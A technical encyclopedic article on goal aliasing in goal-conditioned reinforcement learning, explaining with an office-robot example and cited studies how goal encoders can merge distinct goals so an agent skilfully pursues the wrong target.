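# Goal aliasing: how a merged goal representation sends a capable agent to the wrong target

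## Goal-conditioned agents and the ways they fail

Goal aliasing is a failure of artificial agents that receive their goal as an input. Such an agent usually converts the goal into an internal representation. If two different goals have the same or nearly the same representation, the agent can skilfully pursue the wrong one.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. A classical reinforcement learner has a single task. Researchers have since extended the method to train one agent on many goals, so that a user can pick the goal after training. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys this work and defines its central object, the goal-conditioned policy, as a function that generates the next action from the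 current state and the goal.

### The parts of the agent

One example is a wheeled robot that carries things around an office building. A corridor leads from its charging dock to a junction. The kitchen is to the left, and the laboratory is to the right, with the storeroom further along the right-hand corridor. An operator names a room and the robot drives there.

The robot's state, s, is its position, its heading and the picture from its camera at one moment. The commanded goal, g, is the room the operator named. The policy π(a|s,g) gives the probability that the robot takes action a in state s when the goal is g. At the junction, a good policy puts nearly all the probability on a left turn if g is the kitchen and on a right turn if g is the laboratory.

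Many systems place a goal encoder between the command and the policy. The encoder ψ is a learned function that maps a goal g to a vector ψ(g), called the goal's embedding or code. The policy then computes π(a|s,ψ(g)), so the code is its only information about the goal.

A goal-conditioned agent usually has, alongside its policy, a value function V(s,g), which estimates how much reward the agent will collect from state s onward while it pursues goal g. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) introduced a single approximator for all states and goals, with separate embeddings for the state and the goal. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple example in which the agent gets a reward of −1 for every step it spends away from its goal. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, shrinks later rewards. The best possible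 value of a goal d steps away is then −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, a room one step away has a value of −1 and a room ten steps away about −6.5, so the value rises as the robot gets closer to its goal.

The operator commonly gives a goal as coordinates (a point on the floor plan), an image (a photograph taken inside the kitchen), or an instruction in words. Coordinates need little encoding. A photograph is harder to encode because most of what it records, such as the light or a chair out of place, is irrelevant to where the agent should drive. An instruction may cover many states at once; Colas and colleagues give the example of finding a red object or a wooden one. When the goal is a sentence and the state is an image, their embeddings can also supply the reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes scoring a state by the cosine similarity between its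 embedding and that of the text.

Colas and colleagues treat a goal, whatever its form, as a pair consisting of an embedding and a goal-achievement function. The function measures progress towards the goal and so determines what counts as reaching it. Separating the two is useful because goals that share an embedding can have quite different conditions for success.

### Learning from the wrong room

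An agent whose reward changes only when it reaches its goal has very little to learn from at first. Early in training, the robot almost never finds the kitchen, so it receives −1 at nearly every step whatever it does. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) addresses this with hindsight relabelling, in which the training procedure takes a state the agent happened to reach and treats it as the goal the agent had been given.

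Suppose the robot sets out for the kitchen and ends up in the storeroom. The procedure stores every step of the trip with "kitchen" as the goal and −1 as the reward. It then stores the same steps again with "storeroom" as the goal and recomputes the rewards, so the trip now ends in success. This substitution is valid because the goal influenced which actions the robot chose but not what each action did. The procedure needs an off-policy learning algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose, and a way to find, for any given state, a goal that it satisfies.

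Andrychowicz and colleagues tried the method on a toy problem in which each action flips one bit in a string and the agent must match a target string. Their learner solved strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. They also trained a simulated robotic arm to push, slide and lift objects to target positions, specified as coordinates with a small tolerance. Later variants, such as those in *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025), change the rule that selects the substitute goal.

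Andrychowicz and colleagues note that an agent trained this way with a deep network can learn to reach goals it never saw in training. This ability is much of the appeal of goal-conditioned agents, but it demands a lot of the encoder, which has to produce a sensible code for a goal it has not seen before.

### Losing the skill and losing the goal

In a building it has never seen, the robot might get stuck against glass doors and reach no room at all. This is a capability failure, in which the agent loses its skills outside its training conditions and reaches no recognisable goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) contrast this with goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skills but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. For example, if the kitchen had been at the east end of every training building, the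 robot might drive smoothly to whatever room is at the east end of the new one. In the video game CoinRun, agents that had always found a coin at the right-hand end of the level generally ran past it to that end after the researchers moved it elsewhere.

In slides on the same work, Langosco and colleagues illustrate capability failure by changing the contrast of the image the agent sees. They consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous, because an agent that keeps its skills can use them to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent causes only accidents.

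A low score on the intended goal could come from any of these failures, so *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also scores the agent on the proxy goal it seems to have adopted, such as reaching the corner of a maze where the cheese used to be. An agent that scores badly on reaching the cheese but well on reaching the corner has kept its skills. Predicting which goal an agent will carry into new surroundings is harder. Brown and Young think the field still lacks a principled account of this, so in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) they studied more than 100 training pipelines across more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

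### What counts as goal aliasing

Goal misgeneralization is a description of behaviour under changed conditions. Goal aliasing concerns the encoder, and it can occur in the building where the robot trained. It has two conditions:

- The encoder gives two goals, g and g′, codes that are equal or that the policy cannot tell apart.
- The two goals require different behaviour. In at least one state the agent can reach, no action is right for both.

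If g is the commanded goal, g′ is its alias.

Suppose the encoder gives the kitchen and the laboratory the same vector. Then π(a|s,ψ(kitchen)) and π(a|s,ψ(laboratory)) are the same function, so whichever way the robot turns at the junction, the turn is wrong for one of the two commands. The laboratory and the storeroom show why the second condition requires only one state where the correct actions differ. The robot should act the same for both until it reaches the laboratory door, so a shared vector for that pair causes no errors before then.

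Goals can safely share a code if they need the same behaviour everywhere. "The kitchen" and "the room with the coffee machine" may refer to the same room, and photographs of it from the morning and the evening show the same destination. An encoder should merge such goals. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) requires a goal code to keep enough information to represent an optimal policy and to discard whatever is irrelevant to reaching the goal. Aliasing violates the first requirement, but an encoder that aliases goals can still fully satisfy the second.

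Hyeon and colleagues turn the first requirement into a formal condition, action sufficiency. Write S for the state, G for the goal, A for the optimal action and Z for the code. The code is action-sufficient if

I(A; G | S, Z) = 0,

where I is conditional mutual information. The left-hand side measures how much the goal itself would still help to predict the right action for someone who already had the state and the code. At the junction, with one code for kitchen and laboratory and the two commands equally common, the answer is one full bit: left or right. Hyeon and colleagues also prove that the gap between the optimal policy and a learned one splits into two terms. One is modelling error, which better training can reduce. The other is this mutual information, and if it is above zero, no policy that reads only the state and the code can close the gap, even with infinite data. Their encoder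 reads the state along with the goal, φ(s,g), so it can merge two goals at one junction and separate them at the next. An encoder of the form ψ(g) gives each goal one code for the whole building.

The condition is exact for equal codes but less helpful for nearly equal ones. Two codes that differ in the sixth decimal place still carry full information mathematically, although a real network may respond to them identically. Identical behaviour alone doesn't show that two codes are nearly equal, because a policy that ignores its goal input will behave identically even for codes that are far apart. A fairer test compares the gap between the two codes with the gaps that the same policy does respond to for other pairs of goals.

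### The history of the word

"Goal aliasing" is not an established term. *Steps towards a theory and calculus of aliasing* (Meyer, 2010) describes aliasing in programming as denoting a single object by more than one name, which is close to the reverse of merging goals. A closer precedent is perceptual aliasing, in which different states of the world look the same to the agent. The usual reference is *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (Whitehead and Ballard, 1991), though they had already used the phrase in *Active Perception and Reinforcement Learning* (1990). *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* gives the example of a robot that sees only forwards. It should reverse if there is a battery charger behind it, but it can't tell from its camera whether there is one.

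In an example from Whitehead and Ballard, an agent walks along a row of eight positions towards a reward of 5,000 at the far end, but its senses confuse the third position with the sixth. The correct action in both is a step to the right, but their true values are 2,048 and 4,000, and the agent can only learn a single value somewhere in between. This makes the third position look better than it is, so the agent tends to turn back towards it, even if it started with the optimal policy. Whitehead and Ballard therefore considered states safe to merge only if they share both a correct action and a value. They called perceptual aliasing "a blessing or a curse", since a good merger reduces an enormous number of situations to the few that matter for the task.

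In these early examples, the confusion comes from what the agent senses or attends to. In *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs*, El Asri and Trischler (2019) found it in the learned representation instead. Recurrent networks trained with policy gradient, which adjusts the policy directly towards higher reward, conflated distinct states that shared an optimal action. Goal aliasing is the same kind of merger, but it affects the policy's goal input instead of its state input.

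Roboticists still use "aliasing" in the observation sense. *IntentVLA* (2026) presents a benchmark of 12 manipulation tasks that include moments when near-identical camera frames require different next moves. At those moments, on average, 49.7% of a frame's closest visual neighbours belonged to a different intent.

The term "goal-policy aliasing" resembles "goal aliasing" but means something different. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) examines how much an observer can learn about a person's goal from watching what happens, and uses the term for cases where distinct goals induce the same behaviour. For example, a person walking to the kitchen for coffee and a person walking there for water would be aliased in this sense for as long as they walk the same way. This kind of aliasing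 can occur without an encoder and without anyone ending up at the wrong target.

### Where a goal can go missing

When an operator sends a robot to the kitchen and it does not get there, the cause may be goal aliasing. In this case, the encoder gave "kitchen" the same code as "laboratory", and nothing downstream could recover the difference.

Information about the goal may also be lost between the encoder and the action. The code for "kitchen" is distinct, but the policy acts on something else, perhaps the sight of a corridor that led to the laboratory on most training runs. This is called conditioning neglect. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports it in robot policies that take instructions in words. When the instruction named a different visible object, the policies mostly went for the object that usually belonged to the scene, even though linear probes (simple classifiers that read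 a network's internal activity) could accurately recover the instructed target.

An agent can also fail while pursuing the right goal. A robot may head for the kitchen as instructed but fail on the way because a wheel slips or the camera fogs. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) includes an experiment on this kind of failure with OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that maps camera images and an instruction to robot movements. With the original instruction, degrading the camera images cut completion of the instructed task from 97% to 11%. Completion fell by the same proportion however garbled the instruction was, which suggests damaged motor control rather than a misread goal.

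Outcome counts only partly narrow down why a policy fails. The same work tested a second policy, π0.5, by replacing its instructions with those for another task that was possible in the same scene. The policy completed the instructed task in 28% of those episodes, the scene's original task in 30%, and neither in 42%. In the 30%, it competently completed the wrong task, but this could happen either because its goal representation merged the two tasks or because the policy neglected that representation. Distinguishing these explanations requires examining the representation itself.

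## How a goal encoder comes to give two goals the same code

Training determines which code a goal encoder gives each goal by adjusting the encoder to lower a loss, a number that measures error on the training data. Most losses measure only indirectly whether goals that need different behaviour have different codes, for example through how well the agent predicts where its actions lead. If giving two goals the same code does not raise the loss, training leaves them merged, even if the difference between them matters later.

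### Goals that the training data do not separate

Many goal encoders learn from a contrastive loss, which pulls matched pairs together in the embedding space and pushes mismatched pairs apart. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, used such a loss to train two encoders together. One of them, φ(s,a), turns a state and an action into a vector, and the other is the goal encoder ψ(g). The inner product of the two vectors is the critic,

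f(s,a,g) = φ(s,a)ᵀψ(g),

which scores how much taking action a in state s favours reaching goal g.

The training pairs come from the agent's recorded runs. A matched pair combines a state and action with a state the agent reached later in the same run, chosen so that near futures are more likely than distant ones. A mismatched pair keeps the state and action but replaces the later state with one drawn at random from the data. As in hindsight relabelling, whatever state the agent reached serves as a goal, so nobody has to define a reward.

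A popular loss for such pairs is InfoNCE. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it with a critic based on the distance between the two vectors instead of their inner product. For a batch of B matched pairs, the loss is

L = −(1/B) Σᵢ log [ exp f(sᵢ,aᵢ,gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(sⱼ,aⱼ,gᵢ) ].

For each goal gᵢ, the fraction is the probability that the critic assigns, among the B candidates in the batch, to the state and action that led to that goal. The loss is log B if the critic scores all candidates equally, and close to zero if it always gives the right candidate a probability near 1.

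Eysenbach and colleagues mainly used a simpler loss, in which the critic classifies one pair at a time as matched or mismatched, and also derived an InfoNCE variant. The best possible critic under the simpler loss is a log density ratio:

f*(s,a,g) = log [ p(g|s,a) / p(g) ].

Here p(g|s,a) is the probability density of g among the later states that follow action a in state s, and p(g) is its density among later states in general. The formula holds because a classifier's ideal score for a pair is the logarithm of how many times more common that pair is among matched examples than among mismatched ones. InfoNCE, in the form above, has the same optimum up to a term that depends only on the goal and so does not affect which action scores highest.

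Suppose 2% of all later states in the office robot's recordings are in the kitchen. After a left turn at the junction the figure is 20%, and after a right turn it is 1%. The ideal critic for the kitchen scores the left turn at log(20/2), about 2.3, and the right turn at log(1/2), about −0.7. The policy learns to choose the action with the higher score, so the robot turns left.

Now take two goals, g and g′, whose ratios are equal for every state and action in the training data. The ideal critic gives them equal scores throughout the data, so

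φ(s,a)ᵀ[ψ(g) − ψ(g′)] = 0

for every training pair (s,a). Identical codes satisfy this equation, and no other choice achieves a lower loss. Under the simpler loss, identical codes are even the only solution if the training vectors φ(s,a) span the whole embedding space. If they do not span it, the codes may differ, but only in directions that leave every score on the training data unchanged.

A lift in the office building could produce such a pair of goals. Suppose that during training the lift took the robot to the second floor on one third of runs and to the third floor on the rest, whatever the robot did, and that each recording stopped when the doors opened. For any recorded action, the chance of ending on the second-floor landing is one third of the chance of ending on either landing. The overall frequency p(g) contains the same factor of one third, so the factor cancels in the ratio.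 The factor of two thirds for the third-floor landing cancels in the same way, so the two landings have equal ratios even though the robot saw the third-floor landing twice as often.

Merging the landings is harmless as long as the robot has no control over the lift. Every recorded action was equally useful for both, so the merger does not yet count as goal aliasing. If engineers then let the robot press the lift's buttons, the landings require different actions, but an encoder trained on the old recordings has no basis for giving them different codes. If it has merged them, the robot will choose between the buttons in the same way for both commands. New recordings in which the robot presses the buttons would help, because they make the ratios differ, but a larger network or longer training on the old recordings would not.

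Some losses can merge goals even when the data separate them. Many agents learn their goal codes by fitting a value function, and Hyeon and colleagues show that a code can give exactly the right values while leaving out information the policy needs. In their example, an agent moves left or right along a line, and the value of a goal again depends only on its distance. If the kitchen is ten steps to the left of the junction and the laboratory ten steps to the right, the two goals have the same value at the junction. A code that records only the distance is enough to compute both values, but not to choose which way to turn. A code that also records the direction, as a plus or minus sign on the distance, is enough for both.

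This example requires an encoder that reads the state as well as the goal. An encoder ψ(g) reads only the goal, so it gives each goal a single code that must yield the right value from every position. One step to the left of the junction, the kitchen is nine steps away and the laboratory eleven, so the two goals would need different codes for the values there to be exact. Value learning is therefore riskier for state-dependent encoders, at least when the value estimates are exact.

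Hyeon and colleagues found a similar gap in simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves cubes. Their agents used a planner to propose nearby subgoals and a controller to reach them. To rule out planning errors, they supplied perfect subgoals and compared two controllers. The controller whose goal codes came from value learning succeeded much less often than the one that learned its codes together with its actions. Yet the value function was reliable, in that its estimates mostly rose along the best route to the goal. The success rates do not show which goals had merged. In a separate discrete environment, however, they found that success tracked action sufficiency more closely than it tracked a code's ability to support correct values.

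### Too few features

A code can also be too small for the tasks it has to represent. This is easiest to see in forward-backward representations, a method for training a single agent to pursue any reward function, because an explicit formula defines the code. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (Cetin, Touati and Ollivier, 2024) describes the method and its limits.

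The agent learns two functions during training, without any reward. The backward function B(s) describes a state by d numbers, called its features. The forward function F(s,a,z) summarises where the agent will go after action a in state s if it follows the policy for task z. The inner product of F and B approximates how often the agent will visit each state, with later visits counting for less. When a user supplies a reward function r, the agent computes the task's code as

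z = E[r(s)B(s)],

where E is the average over states in the training data. It then takes the action with the highest value of F(s,a,z)ᵀz.

If F and B were exact, the resulting policy would be optimal for every reward function, but exactness in general requires infinitely many features. With a finite number, the code keeps only d averages of the reward, one for each feature. Two reward functions r and r′ get the same code whenever

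E[(r(s) − r′(s))B(s)] = 0,

which means that the difference between them averages out to zero against every feature. In an environment with N states, there are at least N − d independent ways to change a reward without changing its code. Cetin and colleagues call the resulting loss of precision "reward blurring".

A small example has four equally likely states, A to D. The first feature takes the values (1, 1, −1, −1) on them and the second takes the values (1, 1, 1, 1). The goal of reaching A corresponds to a reward of 1 in A and 0 elsewhere. Its code is a quarter of A's features, (0.25, 0.25). State B has the same features as A, so the goal of reaching B has the same code. Adding a third feature, (1, −1, 0, 0), gives the codes in the last column:

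| Goal | Code with two features | Code with three features |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| B | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25, −0.25) |
| C | (−0.25, 0.25) | (−0.25, 0.25, 0) |
| D | (−0.25, 0.25) | (−0.25, 0.25, 0) |

The third feature separates A from B but leaves C and D merged. Separating C from D would require another feature that differs between them, or different values for the third feature.

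"Blurring" is a good word because, in the same example, the two-feature code splits the reward the user wanted at A equally between A and B. The user asked for a reward of 1 at A, but the closest reward function that the agent can reconstruct from A's code is 0.25 times the first feature plus 0.25 times the second, or (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). With the third feature, the reconstruction for A is exactly (1, 0, 0, 0).

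Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, proves that to get the best average performance over the tasks a user might set, an agent given a code should follow the policy that is optimal for the average of all the rewards sharing that code. If A and B are equally common goals, that average is again half a unit at each. An agent that starts much closer to A therefore does best by going to A, even when the command was B, and better training of the policy cannot remove this error.

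Ollivier also notes that when the state space is continuous, any code of finite length must give some different reward functions the same code, so the open question is which ones. Single-state goals can still all get different codes. For example, one feature with the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the four states would give the four goals the codes 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. But a reward of one half at A and one half at C would also get the code 0.5, the same as the goal of reaching B, though the agent earns nothing from that reward by going to B. A short code can therefore be adequate for commands that each name one place and still fail for commands that describe several acceptable places. If the only tasks are single goals, Ollivier suggests skipping the general method and using the goal itself as the code.

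Which tasks get the same code in practice depends on the features that training produces. According to Cetin and colleagues, forward-backward training concentrates on the main eigenvectors of the environment's dynamics. These are roughly the patterns that best summarise where the agent can go over long periods, and they tend to lose fine spatial detail. In the office, one such pattern might be positive in the right-hand corridor and negative elsewhere. It would separate the kitchen from the laboratory, but the laboratory and the storeroom, which are on the same corridor, might have nearly equal features.

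The practical harm seems to vary. Cetin and colleagues improved goal-reaching with a simulated arm by about 15% in relative terms by using auto-regressive features, which let the later parts of a code depend on the earlier ones. They found moderate gains overall, mainly on tasks that needed spatial precision or differed from those used to produce the training data, and concluded that the code's expressiveness was not a key limit in the environments they tested.

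### Dimensional collapse

An encoder with enough dimensions to separate goals may still undergo dimensional collapse, where its embeddings occupy far fewer directions than the space offers. Goals that differ mainly along the unused directions then end up close together.

Effective rank estimates how many directions a set of embeddings really uses. One common definition starts from the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d of the embeddings' covariance matrix, which are the variances along its main directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares pᵢ that add up to 1, and the effective rank is

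exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ).

If four directions each hold a quarter of the variance, the effective rank is 4. If one direction holds 97% and the other three hold 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, although the ordinary rank of the matrix is still 4.

A second measure is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of different inputs, which is 1 when they all point in the same direction. Two embeddings can point in the same direction and still differ in length, so neither measure alone proves that two inputs share a code.

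*SADL* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tracked both measures in agents that learn by predicting the embeddings of future camera images. One run trained an agent called INTACT on four simulated control tasks at once, including pushing a block and moving between two rooms. From the first epoch (one pass through the training data) to the fifth, the effective rank of the encoder's 192-dimensional output fell from 13.74 to 6.64. The mean cosine similarity between inputs rose from 0.910 to 0.997, as if the angle between two vectors had shrunk from about 24 degrees to 4. Over the same period, success on the control tasks fell from 55.67% to 24.75%.

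This is a correlation within one run, and something else that changed during training could have contributed to the drop. The visual encoder turns camera images of both the current state and the goal into vectors, so a collapse there can damage the agent's representation of both. The agent also learned by prediction, without a contrastive loss. The run shows that training can make a representation less discriminating while control gets worse, but it does not establish that goal aliasing is the reason.

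Sun and colleagues trace the problem to the state of their networks before training, when nearly all of the encoder's output is a vector common to every image. Differences between images account for about 0.01% of the output's energy (the sum of its squared values) at that point, and for only 3–5% after one epoch. The output then passes through another module, the projector, which subtracts the batch average in one of its steps, and the training loss acts only on the projector's output. Adding the same vector to every image's embedding changes nothing after the subtraction, so the loss provides no gradient to shrink the shared part, and the remaining differences concentrate in a few directions.

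The researchers tested this explanation by adding a loss term that acts directly on the encoder and increases the variation between embeddings when there is too little. In the same four-task setting, averaged over three runs, effective rank after one epoch was 48.2 with the term and 13.9 without it. Success was 95.4% with it and 54.4% without it. This is better evidence than the single declining run because they intervened on the encoder and performance improved. It still does not isolate the effect on goals, because the agent's prediction error also fell sharply.

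Some of their other results show that either measure of collapse can mislead. In one run of the original method, differences between images accounted for only 5.3% of the encoder's energy after two epochs, yet the agent succeeded on 92.33% of trials. In another, the share was 0.19% and the agent succeeded on 27%. Small differences can evidently be enough if later layers amplify them, but only up to a point. Effective rank can be high even when collapse is almost total. In ten runs without protection against collapse, its median was 69.4, higher than in healthy runs. Sun and colleagues attribute this to numerical noise. Effective rank depends only on how variance is shared among directions, so rounding errors spread over many directions produce a high score.

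Embeddings that all lie on one line can still be distinct, so whether collapse leads to aliasing depends on which goals the agent must distinguish and how sensitive the policy is to differences in the code. A contrastive loss rules out the extreme case in which every goal has the same code, because the InfoNCE loss would then stay at log B for a batch of B examples. But the loss can fall far below that once the encoder separates the examples that happen to appear in the same batch.

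### Easy negatives

The mismatched pairs in a contrastive loss, usually called negatives, determine which distinctions the encoder must make. *ViSA* (2026) describes a variant of contrastive reinforcement learning that draws negatives at random from runs towards other goals. Random negatives are often easy to recognise. If one visible feature separates most of them from the matched examples, an encoder can reach a low loss by encoding little else.

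Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, found this problem in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes through a maze to marked positions. Each run in their data had its own random walls, which never moved during the run. A matched pair was two states from the same run, and the negatives came from other runs, so comparing wall layouts was enough to tell them apart almost perfectly. The encoder mostly learned the walls and largely failed to capture the positions of the player and the boxes, which a plan has to change.

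Training does not correct this by itself because the walls alone can bring the loss close to zero. Suppose a batch has 256 candidates, and the encoder uses the walls to score the right one 10 points above each of the others. The InfoNCE loss is then log(1 + 255e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.01, compared with log 256, or about 5.5, for random guessing. Learning where the boxes are could reduce the loss by at most 0.01. Two arrangements of boxes in the same maze may need completely different moves, but if they rarely appear in the same batch, the encoder gets little training signal to tell them apart.

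Ziarko and colleagues express the same point with mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Let X be the current state, X₊ a later state in the same run, and C the context, meaning everything that stays fixed during the run. In Sokoban the current state already reveals the context, and then

I(X; X₊) = I(X; X₊ | C) + I(X₊; C).

Ordinary contrastive training is designed to increase the left-hand side. The first term on the right is the information the current state gives about the future within a known maze, which is useful for planning. The second is information about which maze it is. An encoder can increase the total by increasing the second term alone.

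The ideal critic gave the two lift landings equal scores, but in Sokoban it would distinguish the box arrangements because different moves lead to them. An encoder can still get very close to the ideal loss without making that distinction. More varied recordings might not help if each new run also uses a new maze.

The Sokoban result applies directly to goal encoders because Ziarko and colleagues used one network to embed both states and goals. Their main illustration is a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, in which each maze forms a tight, isolated cluster. Such maps distort distances, so the picture alone cannot establish that two goals have codes too close for a policy to distinguish. The stronger evidence is that when they took some negatives from the same run as the matched pair, the walls were no longer enough to identify the matched pair, and the embeddings reflected progress through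 the puzzle. This method outperformed existing ones on four of five kinds of puzzle.

An easy feature can change during a run. Each move of a Rubik's Cube leaves much of the pattern unchanged. Ziarko and colleagues report that in the more shuffled part of a run, simple rules such as counting how many squares differ can classify pairs of states with 90% accuracy. An encoder could score well this way without learning how many moves separate two patterns, and patterns that look alike can be many moves apart.

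If each run in the office recordings had taken place in a different building, the encoder could match most starting points with their destinations by wall colour alone. It could then give the kitchen and the laboratory of one building nearly the same code. Goal images of a robot arm and a small block pose a similar risk. The arm's position may be enough to tell most training pairs apart, in which case encoding the block as well would do little to improve the matching.

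In *Three Steps at a Time*, Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026) measured a related imbalance in the critic's other encoder, which handles states and actions. They gave critics a batch of possible futures and counted how often each critic picked the one that actually followed. On a simulated task with a single cube, a critic that saw only the current state already had most of the useful information. Adding the next action raised accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points, and adding the next 30 actions raised it by about 9.5. A critic can therefore predict futures fairly well while ignoring actions, even though the policy needs it to choose actions.

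## How a shared code becomes confident pursuit of the wrong target

Merging two goals leaves an agent's skills intact. The office robot may have made thousands of successful trips to the laboratory. If "kitchen" has the laboratory's code, the robot will respond to the kitchen command by going to the laboratory just as skillfully.

### Equal codes

If ψ(g) = ψ(g′), a policy that reads only the code acts identically in every state under both commands, as at the junction. What happens in the building depends on the robot's actions, not the operator's command, so the two commands also produce the same distribution over whole trips from the same starting point.

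Suppose the robot ends 95% of its trips at the laboratory when the operator asks for the laboratory. Because the two commands share a code, it also ends 95% of its trips there when asked for the kitchen. A trip cannot end in both rooms, so the robot succeeds at the kitchen at most 5% of the time. For any two merged goals that exclude each other, the success rates cannot add up to more than 100%. As long as the codes stay merged, further training of the policy can move success from one command to the other but cannot raise the total above 100%.

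The limit applies when success is judged by where a trip ends, but some studies count success differently. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* counts an episode as a success if the agent enters the goal region at least once, and separately records how many of the episode's 1,000 steps it spends there. A robot with one code for both rooms could score 100% on the first measure by visiting the laboratory and then the kitchen on every trip. The second measure would reveal the problem, because the robot can't be in both rooms at the same time.

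### Nearly equal codes

Real encoders rarely give two goals exactly the same vector. Whether a small difference matters depends on how sharply the policy responds to it. Let ε be the distance between the two codes. Let L be the policy's sensitivity, so that moving the code by ε changes the action probabilities in any state by at most Lε. Here "change" means total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Over a trip of H steps,

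D_TV(P_g, P_g′) ≤ H·L·ε,

where P_g is the distribution of trips under command g.

This follows from comparing two copies of the robot, one under each command. They start in the same place and use the same random numbers wherever they can, so they stay together as long as they choose the same actions. At each step, the probability that they first choose different actions is at most Lε, so the probability that they have done so within H steps is at most HLε.

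With L = 2, ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the bound is 0.2. A robot that ends at the laboratory on 95% of laboratory commands must then also end there on at least 75% of kitchen commands, so it reaches the kitchen on at most 25% of them.

Researchers mostly use bounds of this kind to check that a policy has not changed too much between updates. *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) derives one from the probability that two policies choose the same action. *Reinforcement Learning Based Robust Policy Design for Relay and Power Optimization* (2022), a paper on wireless networks, proves that the distance between the state distributions of two processes with the same start grows at most linearly with time. *Dual Policy Iteration* (2018) covers the discounted case. If two policies differ by α per state on average, the discounted shares of time they spend in each state differ by at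 most α/(1 − γ) in total variation. With α = 0.002 and γ = 0.99, the bound is again 0.2.

The bound is often loose. If the turn at the junction alone decides which room the robot reaches, only the 0.002 change at that step matters, and success at the kitchen can rise from 5% to at most 5.2%. The bound becomes uninformative over long trips. At 1,000 steps the same numbers give a bound of 2, but two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The sensitivity L of a trained network is also usually unknown. A policy whose output changes sharply between two close codes can still distinguish goals that look merged to someone who measures only ε.

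The same smoothness can be useful. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) train a policy on nearby waypoints and then deploy it on distant goals. They prove that, under certain conditions, a waypoint on the way to the goal gives the policy nearly the same goal input as the goal itself, so a smooth policy acts almost identically for both.

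### Which goal wins

The equal-code argument shows that two commands share one behaviour, but not which goal that behaviour serves. This depends on how the policy learned.

An imitation policy copies recorded actions. If the recordings contain trips to both rooms under one code z, the policy that fits them best is a mixture,

π(a|s,z) = Σ_g p(g|s,z) π_rec(a|s,g),

where π_rec is the recorded behaviour for goal g, and p(g|s,z) is the share of recorded visits to state s under code z that belonged to trips towards g. If 70% of the trips through the junction went to the laboratory, the robot turns right 70% of the time under either command.

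The mixture disappears once the robot is in the right-hand corridor. Every recorded trip through that corridor was heading for the laboratory, so p(laboratory|s,z) is 1 and the robot drives skilfully for the rest of the trip. This assumes that the policy can represent two separate options. A policy that outputs one steering angle and learns by minimising squared error would average them. With 70% of the recorded turns at 90 degrees to the right and 30% at 90 degrees to the left, it would steer 36 degrees to the right, perhaps into a wall. An observer might record this as a capability failure, although the merged goal caused it.

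Ollivier's result on shared codes implies that a policy that learns from rewards should maximise the average of the rewards that share a code, so it tends towards whichever goal gives the higher average return. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for arriving at the commanded room, the trip ends at the first room it enters, and γ is 0.9. The kitchen is six steps from the junction and the laboratory three. If a fraction p of the commands ask for the kitchen, turning left to the kitchen has an expected return of p × 0.9⁶, or 0.53p, and turning right to the laboratory has one of (1 − p) × 0.9³, or 0.73(1 − p). The robot should therefore go to the laboratory unless kitchen commands make up more than about 58% of the total. If it starts in the left-hand corridor, the kitchen may be nearer and have the higher expected return, in which case the robot goes there under both commands and its position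 determines its destination.

If the two goals are equally common and equally far away, an imitation policy will go wrong about half the time under each command, which looks more like unreliability than pursuit of another goal. For the policy to choose the wrong goal consistently, the goals must differ in some way, such as one being closer or more familiar. Suppose the robot trained on photographs of the laboratory but never saw one of the kitchen. If the encoder gives a kitchen photograph the laboratory's code, the policy has only ever practised going to the laboratory in response to that code. This can produce the 95% to 5% split.

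Unfamiliar goals may get poor codes. Swaminathan and colleagues argue that early in training the code of a distant goal is "poorly calibrated", because the contrastive loss has not yet separated that goal from arbitrary states the agent has visited. They are concerned that the direction from the current state to such a goal keeps changing while the encoder learns. A poor code need not match that of any one familiar goal, so unfamiliarity alone does not produce a consistent alias. But once training stops, the encoder gives the same photograph the same code every time, so any remaining confusion will recur on every trip.

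### Why the agent's confidence stays high

"Confident" here means that the agent's value estimate is high and the entropy of its action probabilities is low, so the policy puts nearly all the probability on one action. The agent computes both the value estimate and the entropy from the state and the code, so if two commands have the same code, both numbers are the same for either command in any given state.

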